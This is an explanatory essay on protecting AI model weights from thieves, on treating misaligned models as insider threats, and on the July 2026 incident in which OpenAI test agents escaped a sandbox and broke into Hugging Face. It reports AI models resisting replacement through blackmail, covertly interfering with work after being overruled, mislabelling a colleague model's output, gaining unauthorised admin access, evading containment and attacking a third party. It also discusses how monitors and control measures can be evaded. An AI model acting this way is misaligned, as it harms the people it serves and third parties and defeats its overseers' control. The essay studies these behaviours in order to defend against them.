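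To work out what each level requires, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program had a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Other vectors involve bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired or an armed break-in. Five are specific to AI. In most cases an attacker needs only one unguarded vector, so strong passwords don't protect the weights if an administrator takes bribes. The vectors therefore work like the alternatives under an OR node in an attack tree.

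Experts then helped score how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming an average technology company with SL1 defences. If a vector scores above 1 for OC3 but not for OC1 or OC2, the defence against it belongs in SL3. The team adjusted the results after further consultation. Eight vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for states, although the report's summary says "about a dozen".

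The prices in an attack tree can also overstate what an attack would cost a state. An analyst might estimate that an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

The evidence for the top two levels is weaker than for the others. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the measures in SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The public record can't settle this disagreement because, according to many of the national security experts, the vast majority of top state operations they knew about had never become public.

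### The same file against a syndicate and a state

Suppose the developer of the invoicing company's language model wants to protect the model's weights from a crime syndicate. RAND's list of measures for SL3 covers that threat. If the developer later needs to protect the weights from a state that has made stealing them a top priority, it can combine RAND's SL5 list with the more detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force.

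| | Against the syndicate (SL3) | Against the state (SL5) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats; several people must approve sensitive actions | Five tiers of vetting, with interviews of the employee and referees in the top two; two fully vetted people present whenever anyone is near the machines |
| Hardware | Dedicated machines, which staff reach through software that makes copying difficult | Tamper-resistant chips that decrypt the weights internally and keep them from the computer around them |
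| Network | Restricted, with automatic and manual monitoring | No connection to any outside network, and a physical cap on data leaving the machines that hold the weights |
| Building | Guards or locks, and regular searches for intruders and hidden devices | Shielded rooms with double doors, no wireless devices and almost no windows |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Eight |
| Time to put in place | About a year for most of the urgent steps | Perhaps five years, probably with government help |

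Vetting changes when the attacker is a state, because a state can do things a syndicate usually can't, such as spend years preparing a job candidate. A private company has no access to government intelligence about its applicants. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. That uncertainty is one reason for the two-person rule, under which a state that recruits one employee still has to recruit or deceive another.

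The hardware the developer needs isn't fully available yet. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. But Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and that chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Current designs also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a theft. The coding agent could likewise exceed its authority through a series of permitted steps. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer has to ask for them early.

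The eight layers, like the coding agent's three controls, provide much less protection if they aren't independent. If one engineer maintains five of the layers, an attacker who bribes that engineer would have only three left to defeat. Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to the links between sites by requiring two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on each link.

For most companies, the biggest drawback would be giving up the internet connection. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. A developer at SL5 could use its best model for research but couldn't sell access to it online in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction because they are considering a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to earn more by using its best model internally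 than by selling access to it.

### How a cap on outgoing data works

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are large and text is small. Over an uncapped connection of one gigabit per second, the thief could send out 2 terabytes in under four and a half hours. If the developer wants the theft to take at least a year, the highest rate it can allow is

2,000,000,000,000 bytes / 31,500,000 seconds = about 63,000 bytes per second.

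Everything else that leaves the machines has to fit under the same cap. At about four bytes per token, the cap allows 500 billion tokens a year, or 2.7 million answers a day if each has 500 tokens. That is enough for a research laboratory but not for a chatbot with tens of millions of daily users. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the permitted traffic would need a hundred years to steal them. If he used all of it, he would need a year, or three months if he accepted a less precise copy a quarter of the size. Because compression can shorten the theft this much, the developer should set the cap with a generous margin.

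RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging by the arithmetic, who is right probably depends largely on which deployment they had in mind. The cap also restricts training across several sites, because larger transfers have to be carried on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could synchronise once a day this way, but concede that such training may be infeasible.

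### Ways to get the capability without the file

In distillation, someone puts many questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to three US agencies, six companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, and its measures for SL3 include a limit on how much one account can ask. A company could get round that limit by using thousands of accounts. The resulting imitation may well be worse than the original, but guards at the data centre would not detect the distillation.

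A rival could also steal the ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can run stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen training method improves every model he builds afterwards. A method may also be short enough to pass on in a conversation, so a cap on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak. They list 44 attack vectors for stealing these ideas, including reading over someone's shoulder and getting information from former employees.

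A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers and engineers to apply it. A crime syndicate that can't get the weights would probably have to give up, but a state with its own AI industry could use stolen methods instead. SL5 therefore does less to hold back states, the attackers it is meant to stop, than its cost might suggest.

### Promises and checks

By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that tie security measures to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Nevo and colleagues noted in 2024 that such policies often said which attackers a company should be able to stop but contained no concrete plan for stopping them. Their security levels were partly meant to fill that gap.

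The SL5 draft, dated March 2026, is much more detailed. It lists OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among its acknowledged contributors, but this doesn't imply an endorsement, and the draft is not binding on anyone. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

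There are few outside checks on the laboratories' security. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that placed the leading laboratories at or just below SL3. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people familiar with security assessments, and Reuters couldn't verify the story. If the report is right, these companies can at best stop a crime syndicate and have little assurance of stopping a state.

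Even a careful assessor would have trouble confirming such a rating. Nevo and colleagues say their lists are not a standard that a company can formally comply with, and in 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still treated protocols for auditing AI companies as something to develop. (Three of its authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such assessments.) A separate RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules found that effective regimes need capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. AI companies have draft requirements, but a leaked rating does not adequately verify that a company meets them.

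### When the model copies itself

In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to somewhere its developer doesn't control. Running a model doesn't give it access to its weights, because the model takes in and produces text while other software handles the file that stores them. To copy itself, the model would have to use its tools to find the file, read it and send it somewhere with enough specialised chips to run the model.

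A misaligned model trying to steal its own weights has to do almost the same things as a human thief. Thiergart and colleagues therefore expect defences against states to largely work against misaligned models too. They call such a model a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. The two threats overlap less when the model also helps to run the infrastructure.

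| Control | Against a human thief | Against a model copying itself | If the model helps run the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical cap on outgoing data | Works | Works | Still works, unless the model can load the disks that bypass the cap |
| Only approved, signed code near the weights | Works | Works | Weak if the model writes the code and also reviews it |
| Approval by two people | Works unless both collude | Works | Weak if both rely on the model's account of what they are approving |
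| Monitoring of logs | Works in part | Works in part | Fails if the monitor is a copy of the same model |
| Staff vetting | Works in part | Stops only human accomplices | Stops only human accomplices |

The last column describes a situation close to the one the SL5 draft is meant for, since a company that automates its research will probably automate some of its security engineering too. Thiergart and colleagues partly keep models away from the most sensitive machines by letting them write and run experiments only in confined environments outside the enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the weights.

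One proposal for saving bandwidth is to delete the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. This would make sense as a defense against a foreign state, which could use the reasoning to train an imitation, but it could make oversight harder. A monitor outside the enclave would have less evidence of whether the model was planning something, so the developer would need a second monitor inside.

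A misaligned model might escape oversight without sending its weights past the cap on outgoing data, by starting an unsupervised copy of itself on the developer's own chips. To detect this, the developer would need an independent record of what every chip is running. As a precaution against human attackers, the SL5 draft requires chips to prove which code they are running, and this could also help to provide such a record.

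### The case against strict protection

Many people think powerful models should be easier to obtain. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that open weights help defenders, increase transparency and let more people find and fix flaws. In an example from the same month, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on closed models had blocked some of the work.

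This is a good argument for publishing some models, but not for leaving the others badly guarded. A thief has strong reason to keep stolen weights private, so the public gets none of the transparency that publication would bring. Nevo and colleagues exclude published models from their scheme and leave others to decide which models to publish.

Researchers object that strict protection would slow them down. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Most researchers don't need a copy of the weights, so much of the conflict disappears if they can run experiments through an interface instead. This solution is less convincing at SL4 and SL5, because the restrictions at those levels affect almost everything people do at work.

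The worry about concentrated power is also strongest at SL5, because outsiders would find it very hard to monitor a company that automated its research inside a sealed building with government-vetted staff. The usual reply is to let some outsiders in. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. At SL5, those evaluators would need the same vetting as the staff or a constant escort, so the company they were checking would have a say in who was admitted.

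## The misaligned model as an insider

The SL5 draft's two-person rule and tiers of vetting protect weights from insiders, people who already have permission to be near them. Some researchers now want organisations to treat AI models as insiders too. Security engineers could then identify the model as the actor behind the threat that the attack-surface survey could list only as having "no external adversary", and companies could reuse measures they already have. Whether those measures work on a model depends on how closely it resembles an employee.

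### How organisations model insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) collects the definitions of insider threat that US agencies use. In 2012 the National Insider Threat Task Force defined it as the possibility that insiders will use their authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition also includes accidental harm. The definitions require authorised access and a harmful action but not a motive, so they cover both a spy who copies secret files and a clerk who emails them to the wrong address.

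Terry Childs is a well-known example of an insider threat. As the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, he had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network. He then denied the city administrative control over parts of it. Defences against intruders did not help because he was authorised to run the network.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares known insiders by how deliberate their actions were, whether an outsider directed them, how well they hid, how much access they had, and when they turned. Most turned after they had joined rather than arriving with hostile plans, so an organisation can't rely on screening people before they join.

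At the invoicing company, the usual measures work as follows. Before the company hires a programmer, it checks her identity, her references and perhaps her criminal record (vetting). No programmer can release a change without another's approval (separation of duties). Software raises an alarm if she downloads the whole customer database at three in the morning (monitoring). On the day she leaves, the company closes her accounts (removal of access).

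Martin is a former head of the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. He and Mercer call this discipline immature compared with cyber security and write that many of its customs have only a limited basis in evidence. Anyone who applies these measures to AI does so while it is still unclear which of them work on people.

### The memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network

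Pistillo and colleagues wrote their memorandum in June 2026 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network. It concerns models that work for US government agencies and their contractors. The argument has five steps:

1. An insider risk arises when an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.
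2. Agencies are giving AI models this kind of access.
3. Models can take such actions and might conceal them.
4. The insider risk from a model is therefore "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by a person.
5. Most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover models, and the government should adapt them.

The evidence for the second step is strong. The Department of War runs models on classified networks. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues add that a model can acquire a "special understanding" of an agency's systems and weaknesses, which official definitions already treat as a form of access.

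For the third step they rely mainly on experiments, many of them Apollo's own. In these, models have blackmailed people, reported their employers to outsiders, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues match each behaviour to a category in the government's existing rules. For example, a model that copied its weights out of an agency might be committing theft of government property. Some models also covertly gained access to restricted tools or tried to switch off their oversight, which would make any other harm worse.

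The memorandum includes the important caveat that models may not behave the same way once deployed as they do in controlled adversarial tests. Pistillo and colleagues add that odd behaviour has occasionally occurred outside the laboratory, and cite a coding tool that wiped a software company's database and an agent that erased a user's hard drive. Both look like accidents. They are good evidence that a model can be an unwitting insider, but the evidence that it can be a witting one still comes from experiments.

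The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" could mean only that models fit the definition, which is true but uninformative. A faulty backup script with an administrator's password also fits, because it has authorised access and can do harm unwittingly, but personnel vetting does not apply to it. The phrase could also mean that measures designed for people will work on models. That would justify the recommendations, but the memorandum doesn't test it.

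The coverage gap also needs some qualification, because rules about insiders are not the only rules that apply to software on a government network. The department had to authorise its agents before they could handle sensitive data. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may even pose a higher risk than people, because programmes for detecting human insiders are already running. They don't compare those programmes with the controls that agencies already apply to software, which they would have to do to support this claim.

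Their best recommendation still holds despite this objection. They argue that agencies should keep checking a model's reliability for as long as it has access, instead of checking only once when they buy it. Agencies would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions, and decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. The US government already vets staff with security clearances continuously, for much the same reason.

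### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence that a model might act as a witting insider comes from Anthropic's study "Agentic Misalignment" (June 2025). A version of its main test had appeared a month earlier in the safety report for Claude Opus 4. According to that report, as described by Fortune (2025), the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself but sometimes took "extremely harmful actions" when no ethical means were available.

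*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) describes a scenario in which researchers placed a model inside a fictional company and let it read internal emails. From these it could learn that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. In the original version, the testers also encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The model's only real options were to accept the replacement or to threaten the engineer with exposure.

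Anthropic's larger study tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers varied two conditions, a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy, and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. In a post that appears in the forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Aengus Lynch, who led the study, wrote that either condition was enough. In a more extreme version with both conditions, most of the models canceled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

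These results don't measure how often an AI office assistant will blackmail anyone. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports objections from David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that they had made blackmail the only logical result, and that the model was following instructions, not scheming. He also said that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a laboratory.

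Anthropic had conceded much of this in the study itself. The researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They called the lethal version "extremely contrived". Lynch acknowledged that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, but said the same prompts then worked on every other frontier model they tried. That is a fair reply to the charge that the researchers had only found a quirk of one model, though models from different companies learn from similar text and could easily share a quirk.

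*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends such tests because they show that a behaviour exists and what triggers it, though not how common it is. Security researchers likewise count a working exploit even if it needs an unusual configuration, because an attacker may be able to create that configuration. Here, an outsider who can send email to an agent could plant the story of the affair and the replacement.

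One critic complained more precisely that the study lacked a threat model. He wanted to see a real situation that might arise, a reason to think it would produce messages like those in the test, and an account of the harm that would follow. He rewrote the scenario so that the company was only moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a rival model, and made the staff behave more professionally. Blackmail appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, but the model still took steps to undermine the change in about half of them. He then removed a standing instruction that told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. None of 10 runs of a rewritten version without this instruction showed any sign of self-preservation, but removing it from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

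This small, informal experiment supports both sides. The misbehaviour didn't require the most theatrical details, but it depended heavily on the company's instructions to the model. That dependence is good news for an employer, because the employer writes the instructions.

Sacks's claim that there are no real cases is also out of date. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code. They describe the attack as an attempt to coerce him. It wasn't blackmail, but it was similar behaviour, though one incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted without authority, though they weren't threatened with replacement.

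### Newer models on the same test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on the blackmail test. The company now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Safety training had failed to remove it because nearly all of that training was ordinary chat without tools.

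Anthropic also tried to remove the behaviour through training. Training a model on good responses to situations very similar to the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the responses also discussed the reasons for acting well. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well, even though these examples had little in common with the test.

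A perfect score on a famous test may show only that a model was trained for that test, much like the website filter that elspood's client wrote for last year's attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. It may also have recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. Anthropic says that its later models also did better on a broader assessment, but concedes that its methods can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

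In 2026, Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for other kinds of failure. In one invented scenario, a model had objected to an experiment at an AI company, and the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Among 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid anything, and it did so in one run. Many of the others openly blocked or altered the work without permission, and one did so in 13 of 20 runs.

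The researchers chose the scenario because it produced interesting failures, and they developed it partly by testing it on Gemini, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, an insider-risk team would treat a person who interfered with an employer's work after losing an argument as a standard case.

### What carries over from people to models

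Most of the measures that organisations use against human insiders have some equivalent for a model, but they don't carry over equally well.

| Measure | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Only as testing | A model has no life history to check, but a company can test it thousands of times |
| Deterrence | No | A model has no salary to lose and can't go to prison |
| Limited access | Yes, and it may be easier | It works whatever the model's aims are |
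| A channel for raising concerns | In part | It helps until somebody overrules the concern |
| Separation of duties | Only with a different kind of checker | Two copies of a model are not two people |
| Monitoring | Yes, with gaps | The company can record every command, but written reasoning may mislead |
| Removal of access | Yes | It has to reach every copy |

Vetting assumes that a person's past predicts her conduct. Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual checks, such as criminal records, work history and debts, maps directly onto an AI. As rough substitutes, they suggest treating the document a developer publishes about a model as a CV and the model's country of origin as a nationality, and having a public body keep a register of past wrongdoing. A company that uses someone else's model also can't see most of the model's history, because that history is the training run.

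Repeated testing makes up for some of this. No employer could stage the same temptation for a job applicant a thousand times, and she would remember the first one. A model can start each run without a memory of the others. Several models in the summer 2026 tests showed no cases of a given failure in 20 runs, but the usual 95% confidence interval for that result still extends to a true rate of about 16%. More runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't help with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

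The timing of the danger differs too. An employee may turn against her employer after years of loyal work because of debts, resentment or a foreign recruiter. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed between updates, so it doesn't acquire grievances in that way. Martin and Mercer note that its behaviour may still change when it encounters new data, when well-meaning developers gradually alter its instructions, or when someone injects a prompt. An update is riskier still, because it in effect gives a new employee the old one's access.

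Deterrence barely carries over from human insiders to AI. A programmer may resist a bribe because she fears losing her job or going to prison, but it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI accountable in a meaningful sense. In the blackmail experiment, replacement by another model, the nearest equivalent to dismissal, was one of the conditions that produced the harmful behaviour. Martin and Mercer would instead deter the outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI insider, which makes more sense.

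An organisation can limit a model's access without knowing the model's goals. The invoicing company can give its agent a new credential for each task and cancel it an hour later, whereas an employee usually needs standing access and may resent losing it. In the blackmail scenario, the simplest protection would have been to deny the model access to the engineer's private correspondence. But organisations use models because they can process huge amounts of material, so the models tend to be given wide access. Martin and Mercer also warn that an AI might persuade a manager to extend its access by claiming that it can't finish its work without more.

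Organisations often give staff a safe way to raise grievances, so that people under pressure have an alternative to harming the company. Wiser Human, a group with backgrounds in risk management and software engineering, tested this approach on ten models in the blackmail scenario. It added measures such as a channel for escalating concerns and a notice about compliance. The most effective measure reduced blackmail from 38.7% of runs to 0.85% without retraining.

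This is the most direct evidence that an insider measure can work on models, although it comes from a single scenario built around a highly artificial choice. The summer 2026 tests suggest a limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its objection twice, then interfered covertly after the project's leader rejected it. A channel for concerns can't guarantee that management will agree, so what a model does after its concern is rejected is worth testing separately.

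Separation of duties fails if both parties have the same reason to break the rule. Two employees must find each other and agree to collude, which is risky for both, whereas two copies of a model can make the same choice without communicating. Lynch and colleagues found something close to this when they asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every case the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said the label would have the opposite effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

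Models from other developers were much more accurate on the same material. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. This seems to support Martin and Mercer's suggestion that companies use models from different vendors to check one another. However, the researchers had picked cases that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and a different set might have led another developer's models to make more errors. Letting the judge decline to answer also reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 4.4%. For important decisions, the second approval should still come from a person, or from a fixed rule that no model can reinterpret.

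A model is in some ways easier to monitor than an employee. The company can record every command the model issues and often read the reasoning it writes before acting, while nobody can read an employee's thoughts. In one of the Gemini runs, the model's written reasoning included a plan to interfere without alerting the team, which a monitor could have flagged. Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the action. Martin and Mercer point out that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness.

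Tools for monitoring employees often look for changes from a person's normal behaviour, but a bad habit that a model has had from the start is part of its normal behaviour. The tools also track the insider's own actions, so they may miss what the insider gets someone else to do. In another invented scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found that it couldn't send evidence of a misleading safety claim outside the company, so it gave the evidence to a worried junior employee, told her which routes were open and drafted a harmless-looking question, which she posted. A log of external messages would have shown only her name. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to score this behaviour, because each step looked reasonable by itself.

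A model can do harm by being too obedient, but insider programmes also assume that the danger lies in disloyalty. When a fictional company founder asked for help hiding a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. An obedient model will help a dishonest manager and won't report him. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake and sent the founder's private information to others without permission. Lynch and colleagues think a model should refuse requests like the founder's. They argue that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and carries on.

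When a company dismisses an employee, it has to cancel one person's access. If the invoicing company distrusts its agent, it can cancel the agent's token in a minute, and every copy that uses the token loses access at once. But if the fault is in the weights, the developer's other customers face the same insider threat and need to be told. An agency whose staff depend on one model will hesitate to shut it off, so it should have a replacement ready, preferably from another developer.

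## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The agents had authorised access to OpenAI's test environment, so they fit the definition of an insider there, but to Hugging Face they were ordinary intruders. Both companies have published accounts of the attack, and outside researchers have read the agents' messages and written reasoning. This is enough material for a security engineer and an alignment researcher to each review the same events.

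### How security teams handle an incident

An incident is an event that harms a system or breaks its security policy, or is about to. Preparation happens before an incident, when the team decides who is on call, who may switch a system off, and where the logs and backups are kept. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and judging how serious it is. Containment means stopping the harm from spreading, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password. Recovery means removing whatever the intruder left behind, repairing the flaw and restarting from a clean copy. Afterwards the team reviews the incident and its response.

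Suppose the invoicing company's agent pastes its token into a public reply on a Monday morning, and a stranger starts using the token at eleven. A programmer notices the odd activity in the log at eleven on Friday and cancels the token five minutes later. The time to detect is four days and the time to contain is five minutes. The stranger can use the token for the sum of the two, so the company would gain almost nothing by cancelling tokens faster.

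In a good review, the reviewers look for causes rather than people to blame. They ask why a token that can publish software could be reached through a public reply, and why nobody reads the log before Friday. If managers look for someone to punish, employees learn to report less, which makes the next incident harder to detect.

The time to detect can also be misleading. Even when monitoring works and a warning reaches someone, no response starts if that person decides the warning doesn't matter.

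### Warnings from April to July

Most of the timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. All times are in UTC.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The agents had no direct access to the internet. They installed packages through Artifactory, registry software made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own network and which could fetch files from outside. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential.

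The trouble began in training, well before the July tests, when agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files in Google Drive that the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. The agents didn't need to break in to do any of this, because the shared credential let them write files.

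On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but the route stayed open. On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

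Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. On 5 July, responders repairing it found an administrator account that no employee had created and took the server offline. By 01:16 on 6 July they had a rebuilt server running, had removed the shared credential from new workloads, and had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

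According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board or why it mattered. Responders had described it eight days earlier, but the information hadn't reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

### The attack

At 00:06 on 8 July an agent used a different flaw to reach an outside website through the rebuilt server. That afternoon agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July.

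On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday, 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset built to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its own credentials. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

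Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. According to a later account, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks.

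On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

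By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. A court convicted the worm's creator under that Act. A blameless review doesn't answer Schneier's question about charges, because its purpose is to find causes, not to decide who is responsible, as a court must.

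### How long each step took

The published times allow the main delays to be calculated.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internet access through Artifactory to OpenAI's first full response | 26 May, 18:24 | 5 July, 19:50 | 40 days |
| Alert about the test agents to that response | 27 June | 5 July | 8 days |
| Start of that response to a rebuilt Artifactory | 5 July, 19:50 | 6 July, 01:16 | 5 hours 26 minutes |
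| Rebuilt Artifactory to renewed internet access | 6 July, 01:16 | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| Renewed internet access to the alert that led to discovery | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| That alert to the first steps to stop the tests | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First theft of Hugging Face's credentials to the last recorded attack | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 58 hours |
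| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's announcement | 16 July | 21 July | 5 days |

Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion in about two and a half days. OpenAI's decisive alert came six days after the attack ended, so OpenAI's response did not help stop it.

This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face could treat any intruder on its servers as an attacker, whereas OpenAI was running a hacking test, and its staff had to pick out the forbidden attacks from many permitted ones. Hugging Face was also lucky that the attack was already fading when it shut the agents out. Many agents, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was.

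Five and a half hours is a long delay when agents work this fast. Between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of the machine Artifactory ran on. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved a hacking task the way the task's designers had intended.

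### The security review

A security engineer would start with the network path that OpenAI had permitted. OpenAI blocked the agents from reaching the internet directly but let them connect to an Artifactory server that could reach it for them. The sandbox was therefore only as secure as Artifactory, which JFrog had designed to distribute packages, not to contain attackers. OpenAI had accepted this compromise because agents need to install software to do much useful work.

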